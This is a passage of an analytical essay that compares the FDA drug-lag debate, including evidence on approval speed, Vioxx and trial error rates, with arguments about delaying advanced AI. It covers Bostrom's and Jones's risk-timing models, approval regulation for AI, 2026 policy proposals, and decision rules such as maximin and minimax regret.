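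One anecdote can't show how often this happens, and agencies also face pressure to approve drugs. The Cato Institute (2021) points out that people see immediately how many drugs an agency approves, while side effects may take years to appear. Drug companies and patient groups also usually lobby for approval. Which pressure is stronger depends on how the agency is run and who is watching it, so evidence on actual approvals matters more than theory.

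### What happened after 1962

Congress tightened the drug approval rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the 1962 amendments also required them to prove that it worked.

The pharmacologist William Wardell looked for the effects by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a more permissive system. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, found that the gap had lasted, with 114 drugs introduced first in Britain and 41 introduced first in the United States. Britain was about three years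 ahead on cancer and heart drugs. If a heart drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, a three-year delay means 3,000 people die whom the drug would have saved.

But the number of delayed drugs doesn't measure the number of lives lost, because many new drugs are little better than old ones. Despite its headline, *Drug approval faster in United Kingdom* (1997) reports that the FDA compared approvals of 214 products launched worldwide from 1990 to 1994 and found the United States was by then ahead. Britain had approved 29 drugs that the United States hadn't, but the FDA considered none of them of major public health interest. The agency was judging its own record, though we should also check whether the drugs in Wardell's comparison mattered to public health. Britain also monitored drugs more closely once they were on sale, so its experience doesn't show that looser approval would have worked as well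 without that monitoring.

The economist Sam Peltzman compared the United States before and after the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs based on new chemical compounds each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, Peltzman's 1973 study concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of drugs that didn't work. He put the net cost of the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300–400 million a year.

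McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, responded to Peltzman's study with a comment in the same journal. The study's before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the law's effects from those of everything else that changed. After thalidomide, companies and doctors might have become more cautious even under the old rules, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Economists later used the British drug industry as a comparison to separate these causes. The claim about useless drugs is also difficult to support. Peltzman relied partly on sales, reasoning that doctors stop prescribing what doesn't work, but a useless drug can sell well for years if patients would have recovered anyway.

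The drop in new drugs is well documented, and the law probably contributed to it. The number of resulting deaths is much less certain.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the agency commits to deadlines in return. The FDA later promised to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

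Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even if faster review caused all of that harm, they put the loss at about 56,000 life-years at most.

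How clearly speed wins here depends on the dollar value given to a life-year. Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier access, including company profits, and converted it into life-years rather than counting years that patients actually lived. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) gives the gain as $18–31 billion, which matches the earlier figures if a life-year is worth $100,000. At $300,000, the gain would be only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower end of that range is barely more than the maximum loss.

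A more serious problem is that the estimate of harm relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Judging by these reports, Vioxx, an arthritis drug on sale from 1999 to 2004, caused 1,349 deaths. Researchers who compared Vioxx users with people taking similar painkillers estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, of which 44 percent were fatal. At 16.2 years lost per death, this comes to between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years, more than the entire estimated gain from faster review. An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model.

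Even if the higher estimate is right, it doesn't show that faster review did more harm than good, because a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. Suppose faster review put Vioxx on sale one year earlier and didn't change when it was withdrawn. Vioxx was on the market for about five years, so roughly a fifth of the harm, 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, would be due to faster review. That is close to the lower estimate of the gain. Whether the whole program did more good than harm therefore depends heavily on one drug and on what a slower agency would have done about it.

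The deadlines may also have changed how carefully officials worked. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

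*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern over a longer period. It suggested that officials under time pressure may cut short the final discussions about warnings and labels, because everybody can see a missed deadline, while the damage from a careless decision is uncertain and comes later. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) objected that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out other obvious explanations. For instance, difficult applications may both take longer to review and involve riskier drugs.

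If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the danger comes from hurrying as the deadline nears, and a quick review that finishes early may carry no extra risk. Hiring more reviewers could then save time safely. But the evidence on all these questions is weaker than the controlled trials the FDA insists on. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* says that no product could win FDA approval with evidence like that available on the agency's own policies.

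### How much error to tolerate

Agency-wide estimates also average over differences between diseases. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no benefit will pass, whether the disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) instead choose the error rate that minimizes expected harm to patients.

They assume that half of the drugs in trials work and that the rest have no benefit but do have side effects. Once the trial is over, the expected harm per patient is

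½ × α × c₁ + ½ × β × c₂,

where α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that a good drug fails. The harm from side effects, c₁, is 0.07 for every disease, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. The harm from going without a good drug, c₂, depends on how many patients the disease kills and how badly it disables the others. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Missing a good drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

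Consider a trial with 1,027 patients in each group, the size that the method recommends for pancreatic cancer. If α is the usual 2.5 percent, the trial will miss 19 percent of good drugs. If α is 27.9 percent, it will miss only 1.2 percent. Applying the formula to both diseases gives the expected harm per 1,000 patients, with a death counting as 1:

| | Strict test (α = 2.5%) | Loose test (α = 27.9%) |
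|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 69 | 14 |
| **Prostate cancer** | 6 | 10 |

The loose test cuts the harm by four fifths for pancreatic cancer but nearly doubles it for prostate cancer. The full method also counts harm to patients in the trial and the delay from making the trial larger, so it sets the trial's size and error rate together. The best error rate is 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver, 1.3 percent for diabetes and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. So the FDA's usual standard is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

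The ordering is more reliable than the exact numbers. When the method was later applied to late-stage cancers, the best error rate for brain cancer was 48 percent if 35 percent of candidate drugs work, but 19 percent if 20 percent do. The best rate for late-stage prostate cancer was 23 percent, far above the figure for prostate cancer in general.

The share of candidate drugs that work may also change with the test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which models how companies respond to approval rules, puts the cost of a large trial at $200 million. A company that cares only about average profit would pay for a trial of a drug it knew to be useless if the profit from approval exceeded $200 million ÷ α, where α is the chance that a useless drug passes. That threshold is $8 billion under the usual standard but only about $720 million under the loose one.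 A looser test could therefore attract more useless drugs. Protection against attackers is hard to plan for a similar reason, because the risk changes in response to the safeguard. The paper suggests that the FDA might use looser tests for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less reason to gamble.

The FDA has moved a little closer to this way of thinking. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The agency no longer insists on a fixed false-positive rate when companies use substantial earlier evidence, a change that *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, calls a major break with the past. Companies can propose other criteria, including ones based on risks and benefits. Gelman and colleagues also warn that a company could use overly optimistic assumptions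 to make its drug look better.

### Approving first and confirming later

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug based on an early sign that it probably works, such as a shrinking tumor, but must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 (43 percent) had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases based on further early signs of benefit rather than evidence that patients lived longer or better. Some of the drugs without a confirmed benefit may still help patients, since a trial can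 be late or too small, but patients took them for years without knowing whether they worked.

Withdrawing a drug can also be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the agency power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

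The Covid-19 vaccines are the best recent case for approving drugs quickly. They reached the public under a separate emergency procedure, after large controlled trials. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that their fast approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it helped the wider economy. It also identifies a harm from delay that earlier studies had left out. People waiting for an approved treatment may take unproven and possibly dangerous ones.

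### Why the comparison works in medicine

The FDA decides on many drugs separately, so it can learn from its mistakes. Even after Vioxx, which may have killed tens of thousands of people, the agency and most of the drug's patients could still benefit from later drugs. Having many decisions also lets researchers compare groups of drugs, as Carpenter and colleagues did with more than 300.

Controlled trials provide evidence about each drug before most patients can take it. Patients are assigned to the drug at random, so a large difference in survival between the groups is probably due to the drug. Hospitals and statistical agencies know roughly how many people die of each disease, so once a trial has shown how well a drug works, analysts can estimate how many deaths a year's delay causes. Wardell and Peltzman counted missing drugs without such estimates, which made the number of lives lost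 much harder to establish.

Patients can also decide for themselves whether to take a risk. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* notes that people with a serious, fast-moving illness and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty in return for earlier access, while those with milder illnesses may prefer to wait. A looser test for pancreatic cancer drugs mainly exposes people who have the disease and can refuse the drug, and people who don't take it won't suffer its side effects. Patients' consent is worth less, though, if nobody has told them about a known danger.

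Finally, a company or regulator can take a bad drug off the market. The withdrawal of Vioxx came too late for patients who had already had heart attacks, but it protected those who would otherwise have started taking it. The following year the FDA reviewed the other painkillers of the same type, and one, Bextra, was off the market within months.

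## Does the drug-lag argument carry over to delaying advanced AI?

Critics of the FDA say that slow approval kills patients, and opponents of delaying AI can make a similar argument. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths.
2. A delay would postpone this, so people would die whom AI would have saved.
3. Those deaths count as much as any others.
4. The safety gained by the delay is worth less than the lives lost.

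Nobody can run a controlled trial on superintelligence, so the argument about AI depends on models. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains the most detailed one.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that some people make, because someone who refuses to play stays healthy, whereas everyone now alive will die of something.

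His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would develop such good medicine that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

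(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because the possible gain is 35 times as long as the life at stake. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Launching later is also possible, and Bostrom's timing model allows for it. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

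t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. If research removes a share g of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

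Roughly speaking, it pays to wait another year if the risk falls by more than the share of people who die that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and research removes a twentieth of it each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points at a cost of 2.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 points, so waiting is better. After almost nine years the risk is 32 percent. Another year would then lower it by only about 1.6 points, which is no more than the cost. The formula gives these delays for other cases:

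| Risk if launched today | 1% of risk removed a year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | none | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| **20%** | none | none | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| **50%** | none | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| **80%** | 14 years | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best delay is usually longest when safety research makes moderate-to-slow progress. Very fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while very slow research adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. With moderate-to-slow progress, each year of delay adds enough safety to be worth those deaths, and this stays true for many years. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all.

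Launching on the best date can still be very dangerous. If research removes 5 percent of the risk each year, anyone who follows the formula and waits at all will launch when the risk is 32 percent, however high it was at the start.

### What changes the best date

Discounting future years favors waiting, because centuries of extra life matter less to people who care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the delay in the example grows from almost nine years to 15 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay shrinks to about six years, because waiting postpones an improvement that people want soon.

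Risk aversion also favors waiting. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He therefore counts each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. In the simplest model, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to about 93 percent. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent, so people much more cautious than the typical estimate implies should reject most of the gambles it would justify.

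In a more elaborate version, the speed of safety research varies. Researchers can study only weaker systems until developers have one capable enough to launch. They can then test that system and use it in their research. Bostrom expects this to bring some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He sums up the best plan for many parameter settings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach this stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

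On this view the one-year halt comes too early, because it stops developers from building the system that would teach researchers the most. In some of the model's scenarios, the best policy is to speed up. Under one set of assumptions, a system that would have been ready in five years should be launched after 1.3 years. But this plan works only if developers stop when they reach that point. A company a few months ahead of its rivals may not stop, and the government would then have brought the danger forward without gaining any extra safety.

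The model also overstates the loss from a short delay. If one person in 40 died each year, there would be about 208 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million because most people alive today are still far from old age. Using the real death rate can reverse the model's recommendation. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a twentieth of it each year, a case in which the table's recommendation is no delay. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point. The loss from waiting that year is about two points in the model but about 0.6 at the real death rate, so waiting is better. The difference matters less for delays of several decades, during which today's population would grow old.

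An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. If the risk from launching is 50 percent, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the year lowers that risk by at least about five percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and adds that a government that prioritizes the worst off should therefore move faster.

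He counts only people who already exist. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could cause harms that the model does not include.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks a similar question but includes money. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. Using AI for a year therefore brings an expected loss worth 6 percent of a year's consumption (1 percent of six years' worth) and a gain of 10 percent. At first the gain is larger, but as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth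 ten times their yearly consumption.

When that happens depends on the *curvature* of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start. Jones says both yearly risk figures are made up.

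The second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the middle column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About 1** | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
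| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones finds a curvature of 1 or less unappealing because it can make almost any risk of extinction acceptable in return for unlimited wealth. With a curvature of 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. Jones explains that extra years of life and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. The economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on how much AI would reduce deaths.

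Like Bostrom's simplest model, these calculations compare adopting AI with never adopting it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if the risk can be reduced first. In 2024, Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to include economic growth from sources other than AI, and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people who decline AI still get richer.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI for granted and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per capita. Jones assumes that there is a 1 percent risk of extinction about ten years away, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove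 a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. In ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These figures ignore future generations. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have governments spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. So anyone who opposes delay because lives are valuable should value safety for the same reason. But if money can buy the same safety as delay, a government should spend the money and avoid postponing the medical benefits. Delay is worth considering for risks that only time can reduce.

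### How AI differs from a drug

A drug's side effects mostly harm the people who take it, but a misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone at once. Any one person has the same 10 percent chance of dying whether there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies or a certainty that a tenth of people will. Jones's model treats the two cases as equivalent, though he notes that many people don't.

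Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk of doom can also mean the expected share of people killed. One critic used this equivalence against him. Under that reading, the simplest model would favor killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. The critic added that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

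Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He also said there may be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to progress. Both replies are reasonable, but the second casts doubt on the drug-lag argument's premise that deaths from AI and deaths from delay count equally. If killing is worse than letting die, a death caused by AI may count for more than a death that a delay allows.

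AI also lacks the separate trials that make drug approval informative, because no unexposed population can serve as a control group. Developers do release many models, and each one provides evidence about the next for harms that people survive and can count, such as bad medical advice or small cyberattacks. Applying that evidence to extinction requires assuming that a much more capable system will behave like its predecessors.

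Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a drug. The mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent" (Häggström, *Full speed ahead!*). He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, although he cites no survey.

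A surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs permission to operate, but doesn't need permission to leave the patient alone. Bostrom's own comparison therefore supports Häggström, even if defenders of speed object that the people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. In practice, however, no institution could hold a worldwide vote, and a majority's approval wouldn't protect the minority who voted against.

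Extinction, unlike a bad drug, would prevent later generations from being born, and several critics objected that Bostrom leaves this out. Many people alive today want their children to have descendants and humanity to continue, so even an analysis of existing people's interests should include those wishes. Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also said that voters and governments give little weight to people in the distant future. His critics replied that little weight is very different from none.

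Giving even a little weight to future generations makes a large difference. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, they would then wait 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32.

Jones finds the opposite effect, because future people would also benefit from longer lives. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan forever, twice as many people would be alive at any time, and someone who counted all generations equally would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that gain. But this again assumes a choice between AI now and AI never. If AI arrives ten years late, people born in later centuries still get almost all the benefit. Including them therefore favors waiting, if waiting lowers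 the risk and doesn't become permanent.

Other medical progress continues while AI is delayed. During the one-year halt, researchers could still use existing models to look for new drugs, so the only lives lost to the halt would be the additional ones that newer models would have saved. Bostrom gives an example in which people expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no greater risk of dying first than they would face in ten years at today's death rate.

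A critic objected that Bostrom treats breakthroughs in research on aging as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom agreed that they would make a longer wait worthwhile but pointed out that the research has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early. His answer is fair for the next few years but weaker for delays of several decades, when a breakthrough is more likely.

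Finally, the benefits are as speculative as the harms. When a regulator delays a drug that has passed its trials, the benefit being delayed has been measured, but no trial supports the figure of 1,400 years. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that regulators can't weigh AI's benefits against its harms without clear evidence of specific benefits, and that such evidence was lacking. Proponents of the drug-lag argument can reply that it would be biased to count speculative harms but ignore speculative benefits, and that even a small chance of a very large benefit can matter a lot. Suppose a safe superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40. Average life expectancy is then 53.6 years, and a 25 percent risk of extinction still seems worth taking.

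That result is a reason to distrust the method. People who distrust arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by trillions of future lives should distrust this one too. The timing model is less sensitive to extreme numbers. In the example with a delay of almost nine years, replacing a life expectancy of 1,400 years with one of a million shortens the delay only to about eight years. But if superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, the best delay would be about 30 years. The experts surveyed in the summer of 2026 expected rapid AI progress to add about ten years to American life expectancy by 2100, so the smaller gain is worth taking seriously.

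Both sides of the calculation also leave out some outcomes. Bostrom's models treat death as the worst result, but a small group might use AI to dominate everyone else forever, which some people would consider worse than death. The models assume that everyone gets the new medicine. If only the rich did, the average gain would be much smaller, but the risk would be the same.

### When approval rules work

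Whatever the right speed for AI development, governments could copy the FDA, the institution that drug-lag critics complain about. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Companies run better tests because they need permission, and the results let the regulator make good decisions. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until regulation gave companies a reason to find out. Delay can therefore produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist.

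Carpenter and Ezell don't say whether approval regulation is worth its costs, even for drugs. They ask what it needs in order to work, and find that frontier AI doesn't yet meet several of the conditions:

- *A clearly defined product.* A drug is a particular molecule. Users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change what it can do, and it isn't obvious when the result counts as a new product.
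- *Known companies.* A few large developers build most frontier models, but others adapt and deploy them, often without the information or money to test them properly.
- *Tests that measure the danger.* Drug regulators know most of the side effects to look for. Nobody has an agreed list of warning signs for an AI catastrophe.
- *Visible testing and development.* Hospitals, scientists and insurers all help to reveal what drug companies are doing. AI developers can keep much more to themselves.
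- *Control over unapproved work.* A developer may be able to move to a country with weaker rules, and a dangerous model built there could still do harm everywhere.

AI development can also be dangerous before anybody asks for approval. A failed drug can sit on a shelf, but someone might steal the weights of an AI model that its developer decided not to release. A regulator that checks models only before their public release would miss this risk.

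Some of these gaps could close. Training frontier models takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. Drug regulation also developed gradually. From 1906, the US government could remove dangerous medicines from the market, but companies didn't need approval before selling most new drugs until the 1930s. European drug regulation became stricter and moved closer to the American system, and countries with looser rules didn't cause others to relax theirs.

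Even the FDA's mature system has gaps. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that learning by experience has a limit, because the worst AI risks might leave people unable to recover.

### The argument over approval in 2026

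In June 2026 the Trump administration held back two frontier models without a law requiring approval before release. It used an export-control order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted.

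The Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, called the result a "licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than formal licensing. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds linked to specific risks, whereas AI companies had no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. The drug-lag argument overlooks that the alternative to a formal approval system may be an informal one, which can also cause delay and is less likely to produce published evidence.

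Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against this using the history of beta blockers. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying a frontier model could be worse because such models are useful throughout the economy. It also warns that large companies would cope with the paperwork better than small ones.

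The essay points out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. But most of a drug's development time goes into research and trials, and the FDA now aims to review an application in ten months or less. The essay also counts lives lost to delay without estimating how many people a dangerous model might kill.

Supporters of testing have proposed much shorter delays. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that developers at first voluntarily share new models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Marcus welcomes the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* but wants testing to be compulsory, independent and open to public view. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has compared the testing he wants for AI with the testing of drugs.

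The drug-lag argument has little force against a 30-day review. Even if the delayed model would have prevented every death in the world, about 5.1 million people would die because of the delay, and the review would save as many expected lives as that if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.06 percentage points. If the model would have prevented a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.006 points would be enough. But a review that can't stop a release reduces the danger only if the developer acts on the findings.

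On December 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a stricter proposal, the draft *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. If "use" includes a developer's own use, the testing rule would cover some of the danger that arises before release. The drug-lag argument applies more strongly to the ban, because the lost benefits would keep growing for as long as the ban lasted.

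Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not the regulator's decision. The length of an AI delay would likewise depend on the tests, and nobody knows how long it would take to show that a superintelligent system is safe, or whether any test could show this. A law that required such proof before the tests existed would in practice be an indefinite halt.

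## Decision rules for catastrophe on both sides

An indefinite halt could also end in catastrophe, for instance if a careless rival kept going. A government that has no probabilities it trusts can't pick the option with the highest expected value. Economists and philosophers have proposed other rules, but these can lead to opposite policies even when everyone agrees on what might happen.

### Three policies in three scenarios

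Suppose a government has three options. *Fast development* lets companies develop AI without new limits. A *conditional slowdown* lets them train a more capable model only after the previous one has passed safety tests. A *ban* stops the development of more capable models indefinitely.

The government considers three scenarios. AI may be safe by default, it may be dangerous but fixable with time, or a careless rival abroad may press on regardless. The first three columns give invented scores, where higher is better, and the last three apply a rule to them.

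| | Safe by default | Dangerous but fixable | Careless rival | Worst score | Largest regret | Average at odds of 80, 10 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast development** | 100 | −100 | 40 | −100 | 170 | **74** |
| **Conditional slowdown** | 80 | 70 | −70 | −70 | **110** | 64 |
| **Ban** | −20 | 10 | −60 | **−60** | 120 | −21 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case, which here is the ban. The rule needs no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes. The ban wins only because it scores −60 against a rival, while the slowdown scores −70. The slowdown would win if it scored −59 against a rival, but raising its score in the safe scenario from 80 to 8,000 would not change the result.

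The ban would not have the highest expected value under any probabilities for the three scenarios. A lottery that picked fast development one time in five and the slowdown otherwise would score higher on average than the ban in every scenario, with scores of 84, 36 and −48. A government determined to avoid a score of −100 might still refuse the lottery, because the lottery could produce that score.

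*Minimax regret* compares each outcome with the best that any policy would have achieved in the same scenario. If AI is dangerous but fixable, fast development scores −100 and the slowdown scores 70, so the regret from fast development is 170. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the slowdown. Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed benefits, so the ban's largest regret, 120, comes from the scenario in which AI is safe.

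The rule can also give strange results, because its choice between two options can depend on a third that the government never intended to choose. If fast development scored 60 against a rival instead of 40, the slowdown's largest regret would rise to 130, and the government would switch from the slowdown to the ban. If fast development then became impossible, the government would switch back to the slowdown.

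Fast development has a slightly higher expected value at these odds. The slowdown would have the higher expected value if the chance that AI is dangerous but fixable were 16 percent instead of 10, and the chance that it is safe were 74 percent. The same would be true at the original odds if the disaster under fast development scored below −200. Someone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as safe AI is good should therefore reject fast development here.

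People disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, and scientists disagree about whether it would save the lake, be unnecessary or fail. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because treating it could lead to the worst outcome, a dead lake and sick animals. Minimax regret favors treating it. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary rule, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

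### Using several probabilities at once

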